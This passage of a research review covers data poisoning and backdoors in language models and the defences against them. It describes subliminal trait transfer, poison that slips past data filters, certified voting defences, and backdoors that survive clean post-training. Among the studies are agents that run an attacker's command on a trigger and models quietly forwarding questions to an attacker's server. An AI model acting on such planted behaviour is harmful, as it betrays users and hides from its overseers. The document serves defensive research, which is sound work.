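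Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, disputed this in November. When they chose the best learning rate separately for each rank, the peak at middling ranks disappeared and the effect was strongest at the lowest ranks. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. Penalising large changes to the model also restored the effect at high ranks, where it had almost vanished. Adding more lists strengthened it too, although full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more of them than LoRA at rank 2. They argue that anything that pushes training towards simpler solutions can favour the hidden trait over memorising the numbers.

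This account seems better supported, since it fits the results both with and without LoRA. If it is right, full fine-tuning on modest amounts of data looks fairly safe, at least for number lists. But LoRA is popular because it needs fewer computing resources, so even an effect confined to it would concern many developers.

The student may also pick up something cruder than a preference. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained some students on number lists from a teacher that hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named a cat in 39% of their answers, nearly as often as students of a cat-loving teacher (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). They had mostly learned the topic rather than the teacher's attitude to it. But students of a teacher that hated the colour crimson rarely called it their favourite.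 An attacker therefore could not be sure of instilling a particular opinion this way.

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) found in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* that rewriting the data reduced subliminal learning less than a constraint applied during training. This seems to conflict with another team's finding that constraints amplify the effect, though the two teams used different constraints.

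Number lists would look odd in most training data, and the trait passes mainly between copies of the same model. Draganov and colleagues tested poisoned answers to everyday requests, which have neither limitation. The attack worked even when the model that wrote the answers and the model that learned from them came from different companies. The researchers tried 11 defences that act on the data, including a control that removed a tenth of the examples at random. Others screened for unusual word frequencies or internal activity, or used a language model to judge the examples or rewrite every answer. In some tests the defender knew how the attack worked and what it promoted.

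The attack still worked against all of these defences, though some weakened it. The word-frequency filters and the language-model judges flagged at most about 6% of the poisoned examples, and they flagged clean examples at similar rates. The same types of filter caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset, so bad design does not explain the failure. One defence used a classifier trained on samples of the poison itself, which no real defender would have, and it stopped the attack for only one of the four people, countries and religions that the poison promoted.

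These tests also favored the attacker. Unless the researchers state otherwise, every example in the training set was poisoned, so after a filter removed 6% of them, all the remaining examples were still poisoned. Someone who slips a few documents into a web archive controls far less of the training data. The results are more relevant to a developer who buys a complete fine-tuning set or has another model write one.

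It is also doubtful that the poison is invisible. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot it. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found that the answers keep slight traces of the preference, which people and language models can often identify by reading the data. If so, a better filter might catch this particular poison. A filter that examines one answer at a time could still miss it, because a preference that is clear across thousands of answers may be too faint to see in any one of them.

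### Records of where data came from

If a developer can't judge an example by its content, a record of where it came from, called its provenance, may help. Suppose the same sentence praising an aircraft maker appears twice on a news site, once in an article by a staff reporter and once in an anonymous comment below it. A filter that reads only the sentence has to treat the two alike, but a filter with access to provenance can keep the first and drop the second. The argument about indistinguishable data leaves out this kind of information, which comes from outside the training examples.

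*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* lists several defenses against poisoned comments. Software that extracts text from web pages could leave out comments or filter them more strictly. Developers could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, which made up just under a quarter of the pages with comments in one count. They could also compare copies of a page from different dates and treat newly added comments with more suspicion. Website owners could require accounts or limit how fast anyone can post. WordPress runs the comments on about 85% of the pages that have them, so a change to WordPress would reach most of those pages.

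When a collection consists of web addresses, the publisher can store a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if the file does. If someone buys an expired address and serves a different picture, downloaders will notice the mismatch and can discard the picture. However, they will also discard pictures that someone has merely resized. Fingerprints do not protect against files that were already poisoned when the publisher collected them.

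Text written by other models needs different records, including which model wrote it and under what instructions. Knowing which model wrote the text would help against subliminal learning, which works best between copies of the same model. It would not be enough against the poison that Draganov and colleagues studied, which spreads from one kind of model to another, so the developer would also need to trust whoever gave the instructions. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance records with checks on the whole dataset and audits of the finished model.

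Filtering text by provenance means trusting its source, and even a reputable source can carry poisoned text. Strangers can edit Wikipedia, and a respectable site can be sold or hacked. Strict rules about sources also do the most harm where text is scarce. In a language with little material online, an attacker needs fewer posts to make up a large share of it, and a developer who rejects every page that strangers can write on may not have enough text left to train a model.

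## Can training tolerate poison that nobody has identified?

A developer who can't tell which examples are poisoned can still limit how much any one example affects the finished model. An attacker then has to supply more poison to get the same result. For some training methods, called certified defences, researchers can prove how much more.

### Voting among separately trained models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, built a certified defence out of a majority vote. For the fruit sorter, it would work like this:

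1. Divide the labelled photographs into 1,000 parts, so that each photograph belongs to exactly one part.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Show every new photograph to all 1,000 models and give the answer that gets the most votes.

Levine and Feizi assign each photograph to a part by adding up its pixel values and taking the remainder after dividing by the number of parts. Because the assignment depends only on the photograph itself, an inserted photograph lands in one part and leaves the other 999 unchanged. If the developer instead put the first 50 photographs in one part, the next 50 in another and so on, a single inserted photograph would push all the later ones along by one place and change almost every part. Levine and Feizi also sort the examples within each part and fix the random choices made in training, so the same part always yields the same model.

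Suppose 620 models call a new photograph an apple and 380 call it a pear. An attacker who inserts one poisoned photograph into the training data can affect only one model. At worst, that model switches from "apple" to "pear", which takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the gap of 240 shrinks by two. After 119 insertions the vote is still at least 501 to 499 for "apple". The 120th could produce a tie, which Levine and Feizi settle by a fixed order of the labels. In general, if the winning label has a votes and the runner-up has b, the answer is safe against

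(a − b − t) / 2

changes, rounded down, where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would lose one. With t = 1, the example gives 239 / 2, or 119.

Inserting or deleting a photograph counts as one change. Altering a photograph or its label counts as two, because it removes the old version from one part and may add the new version to another. The same vote therefore tolerates only 59 altered photographs.

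The proof makes no assumption about what the poison looks like. It allows for the worst case, in which one poisoned photograph gives the attacker full control of the model trained on it. The proof also works in both directions, so a developer who has only the poisoned collection can count the votes of the models trained on it, and if the attacker made at most 119 changes, models trained on the clean collection would have given the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, since the certificate rules out only errors that the poison caused.

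The certificate also covers backdoors. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that voting protects against them as long as the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. The shop doesn't need to know the trigger in advance, because it can count the votes on each photograph as it arrives, including one of an apple with an unexpected sticker.

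The developer does need a reason to believe that the attacker made no more than 119 changes. That reason has to come from something other than the photographs, such as a record of how many people could contribute and how many photographs each could submit.

### What the guarantee costs

Splitting 50,000 training examples into 1,000 parts leaves each model only 50 to learn from. Using fewer parts gives each model more examples, but it also lowers the maximum number of changes the guarantee can cover, because even a unanimous vote among k models tolerates at most k/2.

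Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The last column of the table gives the largest number of training images that can be inserted or deleted with at least half of the test images still certain to be classified correctly.

| Collection | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
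|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | about 780 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | about 390 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

MNIST digits are simple enough that a model can learn something useful from 20 of them. Such models are right only half the time, but their combined vote is right 93% of the time because their mistakes are scattered. On CIFAR-10, each model trains on 50 images, about five per class, and the vote of 1,000 such models is wrong more often than it is right. The best certificate on CIFAR-10 covers nine changes to the 50,000 training images, or 0.018%.

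These figures are calculated separately for each test image, with the attacker allowed the full number of changes each time. The nine changes that would cause an error on one photograph may not cause one on the next, so causing many errors at once is harder than it appears from the table.

Rare inputs get the weakest guarantees. If only 100 of the 50,000 photographs show quinces, at least 900 of the 1,000 models were trained without one and have to classify quinces by their resemblance to other images. Their votes may be split, so an attacker may need to change only a few to alter the result. If the lethal dose conjecture is true, other ways of using the same data can't do much better, because voting is optimal up to a constant factor when the models learn as efficiently as possible from few examples. To test this in practice, Wang and colleagues improved the models' use of small datasets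 by training on varied copies of the images. The number of changes tolerated doubled on CIFAR-10 and tripled on GTSRB, with no loss of accuracy.

Other researchers changed the voting scheme. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several models in an overlapping pattern. This strengthens the guarantee, but the computation needed for training rises in proportion to the number of models that share each example. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round, in which all the models vote between the two leading labels. Models that voted for a losing label in the first round therefore still count, and the method often needs less computation than the overlapping scheme.

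### Guarantees for a single model

Training hundreds of models is awkward, and some researchers have instead tried to prove limits on how much poison can damage a single model. An early approach was to delete outliers and then calculate the most damage an attacker could do with poison that escapes deletion. The deletion rule only has to remove poisoned examples that lie too far from the clean ones, so it doesn't need to recognise which examples are poisoned.

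Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied classifiers that separate two classes. They discarded any example too far from the centre of its class, measured either directly or along the line between the two centres. To find the worst case, they repeatedly added to the attack the permitted example on which the current model performed worst, then adjusted the model to account for it. This procedure yields both an actual attack and an upper limit on the damage from any attack. When the attack's damage is close to that limit, the defender knows that no other attack could do much more damage.

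The results depended heavily on the data. For handwritten ones and sevens, and for photographs of dogs and fish, no attempted attack raised the error above 4%, even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data. The calculated limits on the error were 7% and 10% respectively. For film reviews, poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error from 12% to 23%. Reviews contain many words that have nothing to do with whether the reviewer liked the film, and an attacker can use them to build harmful examples that stay close to the centre.

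The good results came from a defender who knew the true centre of each class. A real defender has to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, so the attacker can shift the estimates. With 30% poison, an attacker who did this raised the error on ones and sevens to 40%. With up to 5% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues could still guarantee a low error on both image collections. Even these guarantees are approximate. They depend on the dataset being large enough for training and test errors to be similar, and on the deletion of outliers among the clean examples doing little harm. They also cover only overall error, so they don't protect any particular prediction.

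*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) provides guarantees for individual predictions without changing the deletion rules or training extra models. Ordinary training repeatedly adjusts each number in the model by a small amount, averaged over a batch of examples. The method also keeps a range for each number, wide enough to contain every value that poison could have given it.

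For example, suppose each batch has 10,000 examples, at most 100 of them poisoned, and training caps each example's pull on a number at 1 in either direction. Replacing 100 examples that pull fully one way with 100 that pull fully the other way shifts the average by at most 0.02. If each adjustment is 0.02 times the average pull, the range widens by 0.0004 on each side at every step. The range also widens because the pull of the clean examples depends on the model's current numbers, which are by then uncertain. At the end, the researchers certify the answer to an input if every model within the ranges gives that same answer.

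The second effect compounds, so the ranges grow quickly in large or deep networks. Sosnin and colleagues note that useful guarantees often require bigger batches or shorter training than usual, and that problems with many classes are harder than those with two. Their tests used small networks that predicted household electricity use, detected disease in retinal scans or steered a car. In the retinal test, they fine-tuned the last layer of a model on a rare condition. Once about 600 of the 3,000 images of that condition in each batch could have false labels, the guaranteed accuracy fell to the model's accuracy before fine-tuning.

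The method counts poisoned examples in each batch, whereas an attacker would normally be limited to a total number across the whole dataset. On handwritten digits with flipped labels, it never gave a stronger guarantee than voting did. But the voting defence in that comparison used 3,000 models, while tracking the ranges typically less than doubles the time to train one. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends the approach to removing the influence of chosen examples from a model and to limiting what a model reveals about any one person's data.

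### The largest models with a certificate

In the biggest test of certified voting on images, Wang and Feizi used a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet with 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes. They described it as larger than any dataset used before to evaluate certified defences against poisoning. They noted that a model trained on a sixteenth of the data doesn't need to be as large as one trained on all of it. The computation in most neural networks grows with the square of their width, so they divided the width of each of k models by the square root of k to keep the total roughly constant. Training 16 of these narrower models took 2.9 hours, while training one full-sized model took 5.3 hours. Classifying 50,000 photographs took the 16 models about 78 seconds, compared with 14 for the full-sized model, because narrowing the models saves less computation than expected when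 there are 1,000 classes.

However, 16 models can tolerate at most eight changes, even when all 16 agree. In a collection of 1.28 million photographs, that is less than one in 100,000.

Language models pose an extra difficulty because each token they write depends on the ones before it. If poison changes the third token of an answer, a guarantee about the fourth no longer applies. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) solves this by having the models vote on every token. All the models then continue from the winning token, and the guarantee for a passage is the weakest guarantee among its tokens.

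They also distinguish between changing an answer and changing it to something harmful. Suppose 20 models vote on the next word, with 12 for "transfer", seven for "hold" and one for "delete". An attacker can change the answer by switching three models from "transfer" to "hold". Making "delete" win takes seven models, because it has to overtake both other words. A user who fears "delete" but doesn't mind "hold" therefore has a stronger guarantee than the gap between the top two words implies.

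In their largest test by number of models, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 copies of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to choose the right software tool for a request. They trained each copy on 100 of the 50,000 examples. For the median request, an attacker would have had to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble of copies call a different valid tool. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model without fine-tuning. But an answer took 150 seconds on one processor instead of 0.3. Fine-tuning only the last three layers, so that the copies could share the rest of the computation, made answers about six times faster, but accuracy dropped to 54% and the minimum number of examples an attacker would have had to change for the median request dropped to 163.

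They also certified training on human preferences, using models with up to 4 billion parameters. They divided the data into 20 parts, and the guarantees were much weaker. If an attacker could change one example, plain voting guaranteed the first token of the answer for 86% to 95% of prompts, depending on the model. If the attacker could change nine, plain voting guaranteed it for 10% to 46% of prompts, and the run-off vote for 42% to 62%. On average, plain voting could guarantee about the first six tokens of an answer against one changed example, and no more than half a token against nine.

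In practice the ensembles resisted far more poison than that. Ghitu and Wicker altered 10% of the preference data to make the models insert a chosen subject, such as the carmaker Tesla, into their answers. The attack succeeded in up to 48.9% of answers from a single model and at most 5.7% from an ensemble. One likely reason is that the poisoned models insert the subject at different places or not at all, so it seldom wins the vote on any one token. No theorem guarantees this result, and an attacker who designed the poison to defeat the vote might succeed more often.

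All these copies started from the same pretrained model. If the pretraining data were poisoned, every copy would inherit the poison, and 500 votes would be no safer than one. The certificate covers only the data that the developer divided up. Ghitu and Wicker describe their certificates as the first guarantees for language generation. These apply only to post-training, so as of February 2026 no certificate covered the pretraining of a language model.

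Such a certificate looks a long way off. The gibberish backdoor needed 250 documents, and tolerating 250 inserted documents takes about 500 models in complete agreement. The largest model in that experiment trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting those tokens among 500 models leaves 520 million each, enough for a model with 26 million parameters by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. A vote among 500 models of that size would be much harder to poison than one large model, but it couldn't do most of what people want from a language model.

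### Trusted inputs without labels

These guarantees all depend on information from outside the untrusted data. Voting needs a limit on the number of poisoned examples, tracking ranges needs a limit for each batch, and outlier removal worked best when the defender knew the true centres. Developers can also provide such information as trusted data, meaning examples that they know to be clean, and these help even without labels.

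Levine and Feizi tested a version of their vote for attackers who can change labels but not images. If the images are trustworthy, every model can learn which ones look alike from the full set, without labels. Each model then needs the labels in its own part only to name the groups. On CIFAR-10, with the training data split into 1,000 parts, this raised the accuracy of the vote from 44.5% to 89.0%. For at least half of the test images, the answer was right and would have stayed right even if an attacker had changed 392 labels. Each model still had only 50 labels, so almost all of the improvement came from the 50,000 images that the developer could trust.

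When only labels are at risk, a developer may also need fewer models. The usual certificate assumes that one false label can change a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many false labels each model can withstand. Suppose ten models vote eight to two, and the runner-up would win a tie. An attacker has to change three votes, so the usual certificate covers two false labels. If changing each vote takes 20 false labels, the attacker needs 60, and the new certificate covers 59.

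The models can't all be that robust when each is trained on 50 labels, but they can with 5,000. On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that splitting the data into ten parts could certify the median test image against up to 26.5% more false labels than splitting it into 1,000. Their main calculation applies to infinitely wide networks, an idealisation in which a formula describes the result of training exactly. An earlier exact method had worked only for datasets of a few hundred examples. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also tried their approach with ordinary networks, but had to use the much looser ranges of Sosnin and colleagues.

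For a learner with randomised predictions, trusted inputs also lower the error floor under nasty noise from 1.5η to η, because they show which kinds of input the adversary has deleted. Blanc calculated that on the order of d/ε² labelled examples and d/ε⁴ trusted inputs are enough to get within ε of the lower floor, where d again measures the richness of the set of candidate rules. For d = 10 and ε = 10%, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 1,000 labelled examples and 100,000 trusted inputs. The trusted inputs don't need labels, but they must be clean, because an attacker who could delete medlars from both collections would cancel the benefit.

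### Learning when most of the data is bad

So far the poison has been a minority of the data. If an adversary controls half of it or more, the false examples can imitate a complete alternative truth, which the learner can't distinguish from the real one using the data alone. But Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant showed in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) that the learner can still narrow the truth down to a few possibilities.

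Suppose a grower has 10,000 records of quince weights, and only a quarter are real. The real quinces average 300 grams. An adversary invented the other records to look like three more batches, averaging 200, 400 and 500 grams. Nothing in the records shows which batch is real, so any single answer is a guess. But an algorithm can return all four averages, and one of them is sure to be nearly right. List-decodable learning takes this approach. The algorithm returns at most m answers, at least one of which is accurate to within a stated error.

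The list stays short because every convincing alternative needs its own share of the data. If α is the fraction of records that are real, a false batch has to be about as large as the real one to be equally plausible, so there is room for only about 1/α batches. Invented records that don't form a batch of their own do limited harm, because those that resemble the real ones barely move the average and the learner can separate out those that are very different.

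Real data has many measurements per example, which makes finding the batches much harder. Charikar and colleagues' algorithm first fits a separate answer to each example, while requiring all the answers to lie within a small ellipse. An adversary can influence the answers for the real examples only by changing the ellipse's shape. The algorithm detects and removes examples that distort the ellipse by more than a small amount, then repeats the fit.

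For estimating an average, they prove that a list of about 1/α answers contains one whose distance from the truth is at most a constant times

σ · √(log(2/α) / α),

where σ limits the spread of the good data in every direction. With α = ¼, the expression is about 2.9σ. The guarantee does not get worse as the number of measurements grows. If at least 51% of the data is good, a single answer is enough.

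The learner can then use a few trusted examples to pick the right answer from the list. If the grower weighs one quince and it comes to 290 grams, the answer is almost certainly 300. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model, in which the learner has a large untrusted dataset and a small number of verified examples from the true source. They expect about log m verified examples to be enough to choose among m answers. The chance that a wrong answer fits the verified examples better than the right one shrinks by a constant factor with each further example. A list of a thousand answers therefore needs only about five times as many examples as a list of four.

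Conversely, a learner can make up for a lack of verified examples by producing a longer list of answers. Suppose three verified examples would be enough to solve a problem, but the learner has none. It can draw groups of three from the untrusted data and solve the problem once for each group. If a quarter of the data is good, about one group in 64 is entirely good, so a list of about 64 answers probably includes the right one.

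Charikar and colleagues assume nothing about the bad data, so their guarantee depends entirely on the good data. Its spread must be limited, and more generally, good examples must not pull the model too strongly in any one direction compared with their average pull. The theorems also require the measure of error to be convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where the learner could get stuck, and deep neural networks don't meet this condition. Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee can be uninformative. Charikar and colleagues give the example of a simple linear classifier, for which their limit on the error is no better than the error of a model that gives every input a 50% chance of belonging to each class.

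Until recently, even the best answer on the list could be far from the truth. Known efficient algorithms for estimating an average had errors that grew as α shrank, and earlier work had proved this unavoidable for short lists. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed in November 2025 that a longer list can contain an answer as accurate as one likes. To get within ε of the truth, the list needs about

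L = exp(log²(1/α) / ε²)

answers, up to a constant in the exponent, and they proved that no algorithm can manage with substantially fewer. The length does not depend on the number of measurements per example. The good data must follow a normal distribution with the same known spread in every direction, a much stronger assumption than limited spread.

Choosing from a list of L answers takes about log L / ε² trusted examples, where ε is the error in standard deviations. If α = ¼, ε = ½, each example has 10,000 measurements and the unknown constants are assumed to be 1, the list has about 2,200 answers and about 31 trusted examples are enough to choose one. Averaging trusted examples alone would take about 40,000 of them to reach the same accuracy, so most of the information comes from the dataset that is three-quarters false.

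This saving is still theoretical. The algorithm Chen and colleagues analyse needs a number of untrusted examples that grows exponentially with L. For L = 2,200, that number has more than 900 digits. They emphasise that for fixed α and ε the requirement grows only polynomially with the number of measurements, which matters for the theory but doesn't help anyone with a real dataset of this kind.

Trusted examples can also help a developer choose between two models on the list only if the models label at least one of those examples differently. For instance, the list might contain a clean fruit sorter and one with a backdoor triggered by a blue sticker on an apple. If no verified photograph shows an apple with the sticker, both sorters label every verified photograph the same way, and a thousand more photographs without the sticker would not help. The developer would need a verified photograph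 with the sticker, and so would already have to suspect the sticker.

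## Does later training on clean data remove what the poison taught?

Nobody can check hundreds of billions of tokens of web text by hand, but post-training datasets are far smaller, and developers usually assemble them privately and can inspect them. If careful post-training overwrote whatever a model learned in pretraining, a developer could accept some poison in the web text and remove its effects afterwards. This hope is reasonable because post-training already changes a model's behaviour a lot, such as by teaching it to refuse some requests.

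The difficulty is that training mainly corrects mistakes the model makes on its training examples. Suppose a very simple fruit sorter adds up the evidence that a fruit is a pear:

score = w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ + v·s

The x's describe the fruit's shape and colour, and s is 1 if the fruit has a blue sticker and 0 if it doesn't. Training adjusts the weights w and v. The poison has made v so large that the sorter labels any apple with a sticker a "pear". Each training step changes v in proportion to s times the sorter's error on a photograph. Clean photographs always have s = 0, so training on any number of them leaves v unchanged.

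Some training procedures also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which is called weight decay. This would eventually make v small, but it can be slow. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay setting of 0.1, 10,000 steps remove about 10% of v.

The weights that store a language model's backdoor also serve other behaviours, so clean training on something else can damage the backdoor by accident. Training against a behaviour in general may also weaken it when the trigger is present. Researchers therefore have to measure how much of a backdoor survives. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately fine-tuned backdoors into models and found that the backdoors outlasted clean safety training.

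### A backdoor that survived three clean stages

Hu and colleagues followed their backdoor, which makes an agent run an attacker's command, from pretraining all the way to the finished agent. In their main runs, with 0.1% poison in the pretraining data, each model then went through three stages of post-training on clean data:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on about 135,000 examples, half of them command-line tasks and half general requests, plus about 15,000 examples of safe replies.
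2. DPO on about 9,400 pairs of better and worse answers to safety-related requests.
3. Reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, and training makes the attempts that score well more likely.

They tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that doesn't occur in ordinary text, so the attacker must later place it somewhere the agent will read, such as a web page. The other was a type of file path that can appear in a user's own request. The table shows how often the finished agents produced the command, averaged over three training runs.

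| Trigger | Model size | At least once in 32 attempts | In a single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the 32-attempt figures because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. On a single attempt, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter model succeeds about one time in two with the file path and one in 55 with the rare string.

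The two columns together also show that successes with the rare string must be concentrated on a minority of requests. If every request had the same 1.8% chance of success on each attempt, 32 attempts would produce the command at least once for about 44% of requests. The measured figure was 10.5%, and on those requests the agent produced the command in roughly one attempt in six. With the file path, all but about 7% of requests produced the command at least once.

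None of the three stages weakened the file-path backdoor much in the largest model. The 32-attempt rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the rare string it was 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. Before post-training, the rates were 30.2% and 0.4%, because the model had not yet learned the chat format in which an agent receives its requests. Clean fine-tuning taught it the format, and the backdoor then worked far more often. A developer who tested the model straight after pretraining would have underestimated the backdoor.

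The averages rise with model size for both triggers, but results varied widely between training runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file path, the 32-attempt rate after all three stages ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The largest model's rate varied less, from 87.9% to 96.7%.

How Hu and colleagues wrote the poison mattered even more. The figures above come from documents that present the rule as a fact in ordinary prose. A second version imitated conversations where an assistant obeys the trigger. In the largest model, this version reached only 3.2% with the file path, and it almost never worked with the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean chat examples easily overwrite a habit of replying in a certain way but don't contradict something the model has learned as knowledge. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it separately.

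Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on five standard tests of general ability, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. After post-training, they got the first word of a command right 67.2% of the time (64.6% for the clean model) and the whole command exactly right 11.5% of the time (11.9% for the clean model). They never produced the attacker's command on the 300 requests in that command-line test. On requests that matched the rare-string tests but lacked the trigger, they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts, and the clean models never did.

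### Clean training that weakened the poison

Other experiments have had better results. Souly and colleagues taught Pythia to switch from English to German after a trigger, then trained the poisoned models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor slowly weakened. Among models that had all reached a success rate of nearly 100%, how fast the rate fell depended on how the poison had been spread across batches. One model's rate fell faster at first but was higher than another's after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues had too few cases to explain the pattern.

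In one run, they added five fully poisoned batches near the very end of pretraining and then finished the schedule with clean text. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. Under such a curve, going from 100 steps to 1,000 lowers the rate about as much as going from 10 to 100, so each further reduction of that size takes ten times as much training.

Clean training also made this backdoor more precise. Right after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to strings that only resembled the trigger. Further clean training quickly stopped most of these false alarms, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. Souly and colleagues point out that this helps an attacker who poisons early, because the false alarms were a clue that something was wrong.

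Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the attack's success more. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the attack success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 subsequent examples of harmless requests and answers. They also imitated safety training by fine-tuning poisoned models on German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, between 50 and 100 of these examples cut the success rate substantially, and 100 or more brought it below 30%, but not to zero. For Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it almost to zero.

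These examples never contained the trigger, but they countered the planted behaviour by teaching the model not to answer in German even when German would be natural. The researchers could write them because they knew what they had planted. They caution that they did not test realistic post-training.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, studied a backdoor planted during post-training itself. They fine-tuned four open models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. To poison the data, they added a trigger phrase to some of the harmful requests and replaced the refusals with compliant answers. Poisoning 90 of the refusals (2%) was enough to make the models answer more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger.

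The models then went through clean preference training, using either DPO or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a separate model, trained on people's preferences, scores the answers. Either method reduced the attack success rate almost to zero in every model. In the smallest model, no attacks succeeded after clean DPO, even when 4% of the refusals had been poisoned.

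Sanderson and colleagues then poisoned both stages. With 0.5% poison in the refusals and 1% in the DPO data, the smallest model answered every triggered harmful request. With PPO, poison in the preference data had almost no effect by itself, but in larger models it worked when the fine-tuning data was poisoned too. They conclude that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor but doesn't remove it.

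That conclusion goes further than these runs support. In each of them, the poisoned preference training started from a freshly backdoored model, with no clean stage in between. They show that additional poison can preserve a backdoor that clean training would have suppressed. Sanderson and colleagues also tested whether it can revive a backdoor that clean training has already suppressed. In two 8-billion-parameter models, they placed a clean DPO stage between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned PPO, and the backdoor did not come back. Their results are still a warning to developers who test one stage at a time, since a dataset that looks harmless alone may be dangerous in combination with another.

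The effect of poison without a trigger can fade too. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* also describes an experiment that used poisoned pretraining data to make models favour one company over a rival. For each of three pairs of rivals, the researchers wrote 60 questions and answers, using 40 as poison and 20 for testing. They compared the probability a model gave to an answer praising the favoured company with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models gave the first answer a higher probability 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to this rate when it made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, before and after clean instruction tuning (fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests).

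| Model size | Added before tuning | Added after tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Before tuning, the bias was about equally strong at every model size, but larger models kept less of it afterward. There were few test questions, so the difference between the two largest models may be due to chance. Part of the decline may also come from a change in format, because the researchers tested the pretrained models in the same format as the poison and the tuned models in a new chat format. A bias tied to one format may be harder to see in another even if the model still has it.

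### Training that rewards the backdoor

Clean training can also make poison more effective. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) poisoned the fine-tuning data of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The poison was meant to make the models occasionally forward a user's question to the attacker's server and use the reply. After fine-tuning, they did this in at most 0.2% of their answers, so a spot check would probably not reveal it.

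Both models then went through reinforcement learning on clean questions with an honest scoring rule. Lai and colleagues used a method in which the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose a model writes four answers to a hard question, and only the one that called the server is right. It scores 1 and the others score 0, so the average is 0.25. Because the right answer scores 0.75 above the average, training makes both that answer and the server call that led to it more likely. The attacker can make this happen often by having the server return correct answers.

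By the end of training, the models called the server on 40% to 98% of the training questions, depending on the experiment, and on 13% to 30% of questions from datasets they had not trained on. In one run, Qwen made no calls during the first 144 steps but called the server for almost every answer by step 300. In another, its accuracy on the training subjects rose from 44% to 97% while its call rate rose from 2% to 97%, so a developer who watched only the scores would have seen the improvement but not the calls.

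The behaviour could also depend on a trigger phrase. When the poisoned examples included contact with the server only if the phrase was present, Qwen contacted the server for about 30% of unfamiliar questions that included the phrase and for none that didn't.

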